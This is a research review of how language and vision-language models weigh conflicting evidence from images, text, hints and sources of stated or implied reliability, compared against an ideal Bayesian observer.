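All the figures in the table come from new items in the combinations held out of the fit, where both sources were damaged. The predictions would not have held for a model that fell back on its prior when both sources were poor, or that stopped discounting a garbled passage once the image was also blurred. For Qwen3.5, the predicted point at which preference changes from image to text was close to the observed one on all three datasets, including documents, where the change was abrupt.

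The fit was less good for Gemma3, particularly on real-world scenes, where R² was 0.61. The best result was 0.92, for Qwen2.5-VL on documents.

A harder test used new ways of weakening the evidence. The researchers blacked out a growing share of each image's pixels instead of blurring the image. They had a language model rewrite each passage to give less and less support for its answer, instead of replacing words at random. In one original passage, the brand name Rossignol is clearly visible on a skier's skis. In later versions, the lettering is partial, then the maker is identified only as a well-known French brand, and finally no brand is mentioned.

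The rewritten passages remain fluent, so a model can't use broken sentences as a sign that the text has been weakened. If the original weights had depended on such signs, they should have fit poorly here. Barua and colleagues remeasured the evidence from each weakened source but kept the original weights. R² was between 0.68 and 0.85, and never more than 0.021 below the R² with newly fitted weights. When they fitted new weights, the ratio of text weight to image weight changed by less than 10% for every model and dataset, including three larger models.

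The weights are less stable across subject matter. Qwen2.5-VL's weight on images was 0.78 for documents and 0.59 for photographs. The researchers fitted each dataset separately, so their results support a fixed pair of weights for a model only within one kind of material.

### Following the text while weighting images more heavily

Qwen3.5 gave images more weight than text on all three datasets. The table shows the contribution of each for undamaged items, calculated as the average evidence multiplied by its fitted weight. A positive total favours the text's answer.

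| | Documents | Photographs | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence | 4.36 | 6.13 | 4.77 |
| Image evidence | 3.03 | 3.01 | 1.65 |
| Weight on text | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Weight on images | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Text contribution | 2.36 | 2.61 | 2.27 |
| Image contribution | 2.48 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Prior | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

On real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gave the image about one and a half times the weight it gave the text. But the text evidence was nearly three times as strong as the image evidence, so the text's contribution was still almost twice the image's. The total of 1.00 corresponds to a 73% probability of choosing the text's answer. A researcher who only counted answers would conclude that the model was biased toward text. But the model followed the text less than it would have with both weights equal to 1, which would have made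 the total 3.01 and the probability 95%.

On documents, the two contributions nearly cancelled. A total so close to zero is consistent with a slight lean either way, and Qwen3.5 leaned slightly toward the image.

Text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence across all models and datasets. A model can read the answer directly in a passage, but it has to find and interpret the relevant part of an image. GLM-4.6V's weights resembled Qwen3.5's. Gemma3 followed the text more than either, but its weight on text was only 0.96 to 1.27 times its weight on images. Apparent blind faith in text may therefore be mostly a response to unusually clear text.

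The weights also fit the earlier finding that larger models favour images more. Qwen2.5-VL's ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 1.06–1.45 in the 3-billion-parameter version to 0.97–1.03 in the 7-billion one. Gemma3's ratio also fell with size, but Qwen3.5's barely changed.

Barua and colleagues suggest that the same rule explains why other researchers found a preference for images. They did not test the models that accept sound, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues checked that a model can answer from either source alone, but that is not enough to settle whether the explanation is right. A model might be 95% sure of the image's answer and 99.9% sure of the text's. It would usually be right with either, but the log-odds are 2.9 for the image and 6.9 for the text.

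### Why accuracy is a poor measure of evidence

Accuracy can also understate how much evidence an image has lost. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred images for a Qwen3 vision-language model. The heaviest blur lowered the model's accuracy with the image alone from 85% to 65%, but when a passage contradicted the image, the share of answers that matched the image fell from 47% to 3%.

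Simple addition can produce this pattern, even though it looks like an overreaction to blur. Suppose an image provides evidence of 4 in log-odds for its answer, a passage provides 3.5 against it, and both have a weight of 1. Blur then reduces the image evidence to 2. That is still enough to identify the answer from the image alone, where its probability falls only from 98% to 88%. But it no longer outweighs the passage, so with both sources the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −1.5 and the probability falls from 62% to 18%.

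The same distinction complicates the results of Ghosh, Gupta and Wang's *Which Source Wins?* (2026). They damaged either the image or the text and measured how far six models' preferences moved toward the intact source. When the sources were two arithmetic problems, one typed and one shown as a picture of text, five models moved further when the typed problem was damaged. When the sources were a chart and a written report, all six moved further when the chart was damaged. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also moved further when the chart was damaged.

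Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reliance on each source depends on the task. But under the additive rule, the shift equals the evidence lost multiplied by its weight, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose both weights are 0.8 and damage to the text always removes 4 units of evidence, a shift of 3.2. If blur removes 2 units from a picture of text and 5 from a chart, its shifts are 1.6 and 4.0, so text damage has the larger effect in the first case and blur in the second. The reversal Ghosh and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy, but accuracy may not track the evidence lost. Their arithmetic conflicts also pair two different problems, and the model has to decide which one to answer. An ideal observer has nothing to combine there because the sources are not evidence about the same thing.

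### Images that contradict expectations

Barua and colleagues measured each model's prior but did not vary it independently. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, applied a similar test to images that conflict with what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on one shoulder. They measured the strength of the expectation by asking the question without the image, and varied the image's clarity with blur and noise. Both factors affected the choice in ten of eleven open models, and the researchers detected no interaction between them. Clearer images also helped GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

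Their equation nevertheless accounted for only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error for choices between two outcomes. This figure is not directly comparable with R², but there is a clear reason to expect the equation to predict less well. Vankadaru and DuTell represented the image only by its level of blur or noise, although the same blur can make an invoice number illegible and leave the colour of the sky obvious. Barua and colleagues measured the evidence from each picture separately.

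Damage to the object in question matters more than the overall quality of the image. Blurring only the object that contradicted the expectation lowered the average preference for the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 log-odds, depending on the model. Turning an area of the same size elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13. Three of the models shrink every image to a small fixed size, which removes some damage before the model processes the image. Blur or noise added before the shrinking had almost no effect on their choices.

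### Good prediction and ideal weighting

Barua and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the models' preferences, so a high R² shows that a model's behaviour is regular. It doesn't show that the model combines evidence optimally, and they don't claim that it does. A model that consistently gave text a tenth of its proper weight could still fit the equation perfectly. The rule with both weights set to 1 fits poorly, which is evidence that the models don't behave like an observer that takes each source at face value.

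How far the weights fall below 1 is uncertain because errors in the single-source measurements tend to pull fitted weights toward zero. When the researchers fitted the equation to averages over many items, where such errors partly cancel, Qwen3.5's weights rose to between about 0.9 and 1.1 on images, but only to between 0.55 and 0.70 on text. The preference for images is therefore more certain than the exact size of either weight.

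A weight of 1 is ideal only if the model's confidence in each source alone is justified. For example, log-odds of 6 for a passage's answer correspond to a probability of 99.8%. If such passages were right only 90% of the time, the log-odds should be 2.2, and an evidence weight of about 0.37 would correct the overconfidence. Qwen3.5's low weight on text could be a correction of this kind or a mistake. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because it treats neither answer as correct and doesn't tell the models how often the passages or images are right.

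## Sources whose accuracy is stated

Barua and colleagues' prompts did not state how accurate each source was. When a prompt states this, a researcher can calculate how far the source's report should move the model's answer. The researcher can also change only the stated accuracy to test whether the model uses it.

Small models do poorly on this test, and so do some large ones when they answer without reasoning. With reasoning, the best current models come close to the ideal observer on numerical problems that include all the information needed to calculate the answer.

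### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues began with sources whose accuracy they did not state. They took four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and added a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" In other versions, the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog".

Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B are small open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, the researchers chose 800 questions and, for each question, one option for the hints to name, whether or not it was correct. They balanced the selection so that the model's probability of choosing the named option without a hint was spread evenly from 0 to 1. They sampled 500 answers per question in each condition for Qwen and Gemma, and 200 for SmolLM3.

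The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the named answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend's hint had almost the same effect. In one response, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." An ideal observer would respond as strongly as the models did if the professor were right 91 to 94% of the time and the dog 73 to 79%.

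The average shift from each source was roughly constant for answers with a starting probability between 10% and 90%. For example, a shift of 2.40 raises a 20% answer to 73% and a 60% answer to 94%. The hints also left the relative probabilities of the other three options roughly unchanged. An ideal observer's response to a source with evenly spread errors has both properties, so the models' responses had about the right form, though not necessarily the right size.

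The shift varied between questions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma for the dog's hint, including sampling noise. Some variation would be reasonable for a professor, who knows some subjects better than others, but the questions on which a model was easily swayed were largely the same for every source. The correlation between the dog's and the friend's shifts was 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the model. When Guo and colleagues used the shifts on a question for two of the sources to predict the shift for the third, their error was about a quarter to a third as large as when they used only the third source's average effect.

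### Accuracies from 0 to 100%

Next, the researchers told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. The prompt described a predictor that was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong options, as the formula for the ideal shift assumes. Each model answered 200 questions at each of nine stated accuracies. The predictor named the same option each time, so only the stated accuracy changed.

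| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the ideal shift grows by 5.89. Qwen's shift grew by 1.46, a quarter as much, and Gemma's by 0.40, or 7%. Both models also moved toward the answer the predictor named when its accuracy was at or below chance. Without a hint, each model chose that answer 49% of the time. When told that the predictor was never right, Qwen chose the predictor's answer 79% of the time and Gemma 73%. An ideal observer that believed this would never choose it.

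When a source's stated accuracy is 95%, Qwen's shift of 3.99 is almost exactly ideal. A researcher who tested only very accurate sources could conclude that Qwen weights sources correctly, even though it responds nearly as strongly to much less accurate ones.

The measurement method explains little of this. With 200 samples, the half-count correction caps the measured log-odds at 6.0, so it understates the largest positive shifts, but it can't make a negative shift look positive.

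### Negation, malice and warnings

The models could move away from an answer when the professor in the hint rejected it. When the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. If a predictor that is never right names X, then X is also wrong, but the model has to work that out.

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This reduced the average shift to 0.44 in both models, which was well below the shift for the dog but still positive. An ideal observer should move away from the named answer if the malicious actor knows the right answer, and ignore the hint if the actor is guessing. In one response, Gemma treated the hint as an instruction to choose the actor's answer, and in another it rejected the answer because of who had suggested it.

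Qwen's responses to ordinary hints partly predicted which questions were vulnerable to the malicious hint. The test used only questions on which the hint named a wrong answer. On the fifth of these where Qwen had responded most to its friend, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 on a random selection.

An explicit warning also helped only partly. The researchers placed hints inside an excerpt from a fictional question-and-answer page and told the models that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on its answer. In Qwen, the warning reduced the professor's shift from 3.67 to 1.71 and the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma, it reduced the professor's shift from 3.60 to 2.06 and the dog's from 3.18 to 1.63.

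### Training that rewards following hints

Guo and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to follow hints during training. Developers often train a model by rewarding some of its answers and penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the model receives a reward R whenever it chooses the hinted answer, and the penalty has strength β. The model then does best by raising the log-odds of the hinted answer by R/β. If the reward is the same for every source, the increase is the same whether the hint comes from a professor or a dog.

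This increase is the difference that training makes to the answer when the hint is present. The experiments on language models measure something else, the difference that a hint makes after training. The researchers connect the two with the equation

final shift = A + B − C

where A is the shift that the hint caused before training, B is the increase due to training when the hint is present, and C is the change due to training when there is no hint. C need not be zero even if every training prompt contains a hint, because the model uses the same parameters with and without one.

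The researchers tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. The model first learned 800 artificial four-answer questions and two sources of hints. One source was uninformative, so its ideal shift was 0. The other was right about 47.5% of the time, so its ideal shift was 1. They then rewarded the model equally for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6, so B should approach 1.67.

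After 5,000 training steps, the uninformative source had a substantial positive effect, and the informative one had a larger one. The average shift was roughly constant over the middle range of starting probabilities, as in the language models. Some questions had also become more susceptible to both sources, although neither the initial lessons nor the reward had targeted them. The correlation between the two sources' shifts was 0.80 but fell to 0.32 once the researchers removed the contribution of C, so most of this shared susceptibility came from changes in the answers without hints.

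The experiment shows that rewarding hint-following can produce these patterns, but not that it did so in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3. Guo and colleagues had no access to those models' training and say they have not established the cause. They also chose to analyse one stage of the transformer's training because the curves at that stage looked like the language models', so the resemblance is weak evidence.

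Even if the explanation is right, it covers only part of the result. A reward that is the same for every source raises all the shifts by the same amount, so it can explain why a useless source has a positive effect, but not why the effect hardly grows with accuracy. If a model's shift had grown by the ideal 5.89 between stated accuracies of 5% and 95% before such training, it would still do so afterward. Qwen and Gemma may therefore have made little use of stated accuracies even before this training. The transformer experiment doesn't test this, because its two sources had labels instead of percentages.

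### Larger models answering without reasoning

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models larger than those Guo and colleagues tested: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 5,000 exam questions, in English and four Indian languages, with a single letter and no reasoning.

Each prompt said that "a source that is correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option, where N was 20, 50 or 90. For comparison, another version attributed the same option to a subject expert. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

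| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy, and Claude responded to the rise from 50% to 90%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B hardly responded. GPT-5.4 rarely switched, whereas Qwen3-32B switched on about a quarter of the questions whatever the stated accuracy. All four switched more often for the expert than for the source that was right 90% of the time, although the difference for Gemma could be due to chance.

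These percentages don't measure evidence weights, because the effect of a hint on the chosen answer also depends on how sure the model was. But an ideal observer should usually switch more often as the source's stated accuracy rises. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time should multiply the odds of the answer it names by 2.25, and one that is right 90% of the time by 81. A model could justifiably ignore even the better source if it were almost certain of its own answer, but GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a hint, so near-certainty would often have been unjustified.

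The smallest percentages are also uncertain because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant extra sentence made a model switch to the same wrong option. So a rate of 2% may have nothing to do with the source.

An earlier paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), directly compared models' responses to stated accuracies with those of an ideal observer. Models chose which of two latitudes was a given city's, then received advice from a second, fictional model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100%. An ideal observer that is 75% sure of its answer would become 56% sure if an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice.

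This is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant shifts that Guo and colleagues found, since a constant shift is the same size whether the hint supports or contradicts the model's own view. One difference is that Guo and colleagues gave the hint with the question, while Kumaran and colleagues gave the advice after the model had answered, so the model may have treated disagreement as criticism.

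### Descriptions with a stated precision

The most direct evidence on current frontier models comes from Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They gave models a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next number. The best prediction is an estimate of the distribution's mean. Some prompts also described that mean, for instance by saying that it was itself drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10.

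The examples and the description are both cues to the average, and the prompt gives how reliable each is. A description with a standard deviation of 10 is as reliable as (60/10)² = 36 examples, so with four examples its ideal cue weight is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.90. If the standard deviation is 30 instead, the description is as reliable as four examples and its ideal weight is 0.50.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the description helped a model by its *effective sample size*, the number of extra examples that would reduce the model's error as much. On their 200 test problems, the ideal observer gained the equivalent of 34.6 examples from the more precise description. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol gained 10, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 5.8 and Gemma 4 31B gained 2.0. With reasoning, all three gained about 35.

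The models might have done well only because the more precise descriptions were closer to the truth. To check this, the researchers kept those descriptions but gave their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. An ideal observer using the stated value of 30 relies less on the descriptions, and its gain fell from 34.6 to 13.7. With reasoning, the three models' gains fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated standard deviation.

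Reasoning did not help every model this much. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, gained only 6.2. With four examples, about half of its answers repeated the mean given in the description. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its reasoned answers, and some of these errors were large enough to affect its average error. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models from several families did not update accurately without reasoning.

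Guo and colleagues' models reasoned too, yet barely used the stated accuracy. They were much smaller than GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.6, and their task was different. On an exam question, the model has to estimate its confidence in each option and then combine that estimate with the hint. In Nguyen and colleagues' task, the prompt supplies every number, and the model only has to recognise the formula and apply it. A model that succeeds at this may still weight a source poorly when part of the evidence is its own knowledge.

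### A 50% chance of being wrong

Nguyen and colleagues then added a warning that the description might be wrong. In one version, they told the model there was a 50% chance that it was wrong, in which case the average was "unknown". The ideal observer starts with a 50% probability that the description is right, then revises that probability using the examples.

Suppose the description gives a mean of 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and that if it is wrong, the average is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. A single example of 520 raises the probability that the description is right to about 85%, while a single example of 700 lowers it to about 4%. After seeing 700, the ideal observer nearly ignores the description and predicts 692.

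Another approach, *fixed-weight averaging*, keeps the probability that the description is right at 50% whatever the examples show. The observer makes one prediction assuming the description is right and another assuming it is wrong, then averages the two. After an example of 700, the predictions are 515 and 700, so the answer is 608.

When the alternative was left unknown, several models gave answers close to those predicted by fixed-weight averaging. GPT-6 Sol's answer was within 2 of the prediction on 89% of trials, Opus 4.6's on 80% and Gemma 4 31B's on 100%. The researchers also measured how much each model's reliance on the description changed with the ideal probability. This slope would be 1 for an ideal observer and 0 for fixed-weight averaging.

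| Model, with reasoning | Alternative unknown | Alternative stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.06 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.02 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.00 | not tested |

The right-hand column shows what happened when the prompt said that a wrong description meant that the average was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. The three models tested then revised their reliance almost exactly as the ideal observer did. Fixed-weight averaging was therefore not a general inability to update. (The slope of 0.00 for gpt-oss-20b has a different cause, since it largely ignored the warning and gave the description a weight of more than 0.8.)

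The missing information matters because an observer can't tell how well the examples support the description without knowing how probable they would be if it were false. If the alternative range were 0 to 2,000 instead of 100 to 999, the example of 520 would raise the probability to about 93%, not 85%. No single answer is ideal when the alternative is unknown, but the probability should still depend on the examples under any definite alternative that makes different predictions from the description. Keeping the probability at exactly 50% avoids choosing an alternative but ignores the evidence the examples provide about the description.

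The researchers also tested the models with descriptions that were wrong as often as the prompt said. At a stated reliability of 90%, with the alternative specified, the ideal observer gained the equivalent of 5.0 examples and fixed-weight averaging gained 0.3, so almost all of the ideal observer's benefit came from recognising the wrong descriptions. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 gained 5.0, GPT-6 Sol gained 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 gained 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 gained 1.0 and GPT-6 Sol gained 0.9.

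Models could also do this when the description was a rule in words. In another experiment, they had to infer which of 60 rules a company used to sort messages, using a note that had a 50% chance of being wrong. The prompt said that if the note was wrong, all 60 rules were equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the predictions for which the ideal observer and fixed-weight averaging disagreed. After four sorted messages, Haiku 5.5 with reasoning was closer to the ideal observer on 99% of these, and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on 87%. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol was closer on only 45%.

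In the coin-tossing prompts of *Same Answer, Different Future*, a source with a record of 95% or 55% accuracy estimates the chance of heads. These prompts also don't say what to expect if the estimate is wrong. An ideal observer should give the less accurate source less weight from the start and abandon its estimate once new tosses contradict it. Of six open models answering without reasoning, only Qwen3-32B did both. Its estimate initially moved by 82% of any change in the less accurate source's estimate, compared with 99% for the more accurate source. After sixteen new tosses, the less accurate source kept 45% of its initial influence, and the more accurate one kept 83%. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Gemma-3-12B gave the less accurate source less weight at the start but didn't abandon its estimate later, while Qwen3-8B abandoned the estimate without giving it less weight at the start.

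### Standard errors and plus-or-minus signs

Nguyen and colleagues give a full probability distribution in their main prompts. Few real sources do this, so the researchers also tested Haiku 5.5 with three more familiar wordings. One gave an earlier estimate "with a standard error of" a certain amount. When the model reasoned about this version, 99% of its answers were within 2 of the ideal prediction.

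The other two wordings were "about 510, give or take 10" and "510 ± 10", with the numbers varying between prompts. Haiku 5.5 often answered these without reasoning. When it did reason, it still repeated the first number in 71% of answers to the "give or take" wording and 91% of answers to the "±" wording. When there were four examples and the description was as reliable as one of them, the ideal weight on the description was 0.20. Haiku 5.5 gave it a weight of 0.72 with "give or take" and 0.93 with "±".

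Ambiguity may explain part of this difference. A "±" can mean a standard deviation, a 95% interval or the largest possible error, and either of the last two would make the description more reliable than the researchers assumed. If "± 60" is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 31, and the ideal weight with four examples rises from 0.20 to 0.49, which is still well below 0.93.

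## Sources whose reliability must be judged

Most sources have no stated accuracy. A web page, a colleague's message or another model's answer may come with a name, an explanation or a history of earlier answers, and a language model has to use these to judge how much to rely on it. An ideal observer would estimate the source's reliability and weight its evidence accordingly.

A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and fail to use that judgement. Suppose a prompt gives two figures for a town's population, one from the national statistics office and one from an anonymous forum post. If the office is nine times as reliable, the ideal weight on its figure is 0.9. A model that answers halfway between the two figures may rate the sources as equally reliable, or it may rate the office far higher and average the figures anyway. Researchers can't tell which error occurred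 from the answer alone, so they have to ask for the judgement separately. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment, for example, Qwen3.8-27B could identify which source had the better track record but did not use that judgement in its choices.

### News outlets

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests for both failures with real news outlets. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, covers 132 outlets and measures each one's reliability by a score that combines several organisations' ratings. Half the outlets score above a cut-off of 0.7 and half below, and each half has equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very popular outlets.

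A model first answered a numerical question, such as what the ratio of teachers to pupils was in Haiti in 1984. The researchers then told it that a certain outlet gave another figure, and asked what it thought now. The outlet's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Thirteen models, none newer than GPT-5, completed about 670,000 trials.

The main measure is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. When two outlets gave figures with the same multiplier for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet in only 51 or 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. The overall correlation was higher for popularity (0.07) than for reliability (0.03), but both are tiny. GPT-5 did no better than older models. Telling two of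 the models that they had found the figure themselves in a web search did not change the results.

Another prompt told the models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside scores, so the models judged the outlets moderately well. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only at 0.089 with the outside scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge outlets and also underuse their own judgements, since 0.46 is far below 1.

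But a model that used its own judgements of reliability perfectly would also score below 1, because the size of each change depends on how far the outlet's figure is from the model's own answer. Suppose the model's answer is 10,000 and an outlet it distrusts says 20,000. If it gives the outlet a weight of 0.1, its answer moves by 1,000. On another question, its answer is 20 and an outlet it trusts says 40. Even with a weight of 0.9, its answer moves by only 18. Dividing each change by the distance between the two figures, as a cue weight does, would remove this problem.

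The 0.46 also looks too high, because the models rated each outlet after seeing its figure. An absurd figure could therefore cause both a low rating and a small change, regardless of how the model would otherwise have rated the outlet. If the ratings had reflected only the outlets, the correlation between changes and outside scores should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice the observed value.

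Learn2Discern requires a more reliable source to produce a larger change, a principle that 96% of 144 surveyed chatbot users endorsed, but it doesn't specify how much larger. It can therefore be used to check the order of the weights a model gives to sources, but not their size. Even the correct order depends on how reliability is defined. The researchers assigned figures to outlets regardless of their reliability scores, so every outlet was right on about a fifth of the trials, and an observer who knew this would have treated them all alike. The models had no way to learn this, but they might still reasonably have doubted whether good journalism makes an outlet more accurate about Haitian school statistics.

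### Invented sources and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed the effect of a source's reputation by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same fictional person, place or organisation, but they differed in one value, such as a nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. The models answered without reasoning first.

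Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 15 contrasts and 13 models, the stated preference matched the direction of the preference in the model's choices and was stronger in 139 of 195 cases. In 38 cases it went in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B, for example, favoured younger people's facts over older people's but rated older people as more credible. A model's stated opinion of a source is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the source influences it.

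These preferences measure only influence. The researchers decline to say which order would be correct, and no one could determine it, since the sources and facts are invented. But one condition of their repetition experiment has a right answer. An ideal observer would ignore a second copy of a table from the same source, because it adds no evidence. Independent agreement from a second source is extra evidence and should have some effect.

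The models responded much more to repeated text than to additional sources. When a government agency supported one answer and a social media user supported the other, showing the user's table twice shifted the models' average preference by 30 percentage points, enough to make them side with the user. Showing the table once but naming two users as its sources shifted the preference by only 6 points. Giving each of the two users a separate copy shifted it by 34 points, so most of the apparent effect of a majority came from the repetition.

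Telling models not to let repetition influence their choice weakened its effect, but the repeated answer usually still got too much support. Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and added a prompt about credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7, even though the training included neither kind of source.

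### Impossible statistics

A source's account of its own methods can also show how reliable it is, if the reader checks it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate:

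- the estimate alone
- a plausible method without statistics
- the same method with valid statistics
- the same method with impossible statistics
- technical jargon about a method unsuited to the task
- the same jargon with statistics

Six models completed more than a million trials.

In the retention scenario, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval such as 74.97% to 75.03%, from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide, and an interval of 0.06 points would require about 8 million customers. The advertising scenario reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to divide them, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and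 clinical cases, when the highest published values are about 0.87. This correlation is extremely implausible, but less clearly impossible than the other two statistics.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a version of the weight of advice that replaces the first estimate with the average of the other sources. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the plausible method raised the analyst's weight, and adding impossible statistics raised it about 74% as much. Unsuitable methods had little influence, so the models did distinguish between kinds of analysis.

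The study does not specify how much weight an ideal observer would give the analyst. Its only standard is that a message with impossible statistics should carry no more weight than the same message without statistics. An ideal observer might even trust the analyst less after seeing such numbers, because they suggest carelessness or fraud.

Scenarios differ widely around the 74% average. The table gives the analyst's percentage share of the four sources' total influence, over all patterns of agreement. If the sources had equal influence, each one's share would be 25%.

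| Model | Retention, no statistics | Retention, valid | Retention, impossible | Disease, no statistics | Disease, valid | Disease, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
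| Qwen 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no more influence than a message without statistics, as the standard requires. The other three gave it about half to two thirds of the extra influence they gave a valid one. In the disease scenario, all six models gave the implausible correlation more influence than the valid one. In the advertising scenario, every model gave the impossible p-value at least as much influence as the valid one.

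To test whether the models could recognise the errors, the researchers showed them the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a review counts as recognition only if it named the specific error. All six models named the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five named the implausible correlation in 75 to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. None named the impossible p-value in more than 23%.

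The models therefore failed in different ways across the scenarios. In the advertising scenario, most models could not recognise the error, so they had no correct judgement to use. The disease scenario is the best evidence that models can recognise an error and still be swayed by it, at least for the five models that usually named the error. The three weaker models did the same to a lesser extent in the retention scenario.

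The models' written reasoning shows some of this. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of trials, but endorsed the analyst anyway in roughly half to three quarters of those trials. Sonnet called one interval "suspicious" and then decided to give the analyst's work "significant weight". In the other two scenarios, the models rarely questioned the statistic.

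Pradhan and Goley also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to separate valid from impossible statistics in one scenario, then tested it in another. When the models read the claim alone, the classifier scored an average of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When they read the whole thread, it scored 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo. Models may therefore often fail to use a judgement because they never make it, as nothing in the task prompts them to check.

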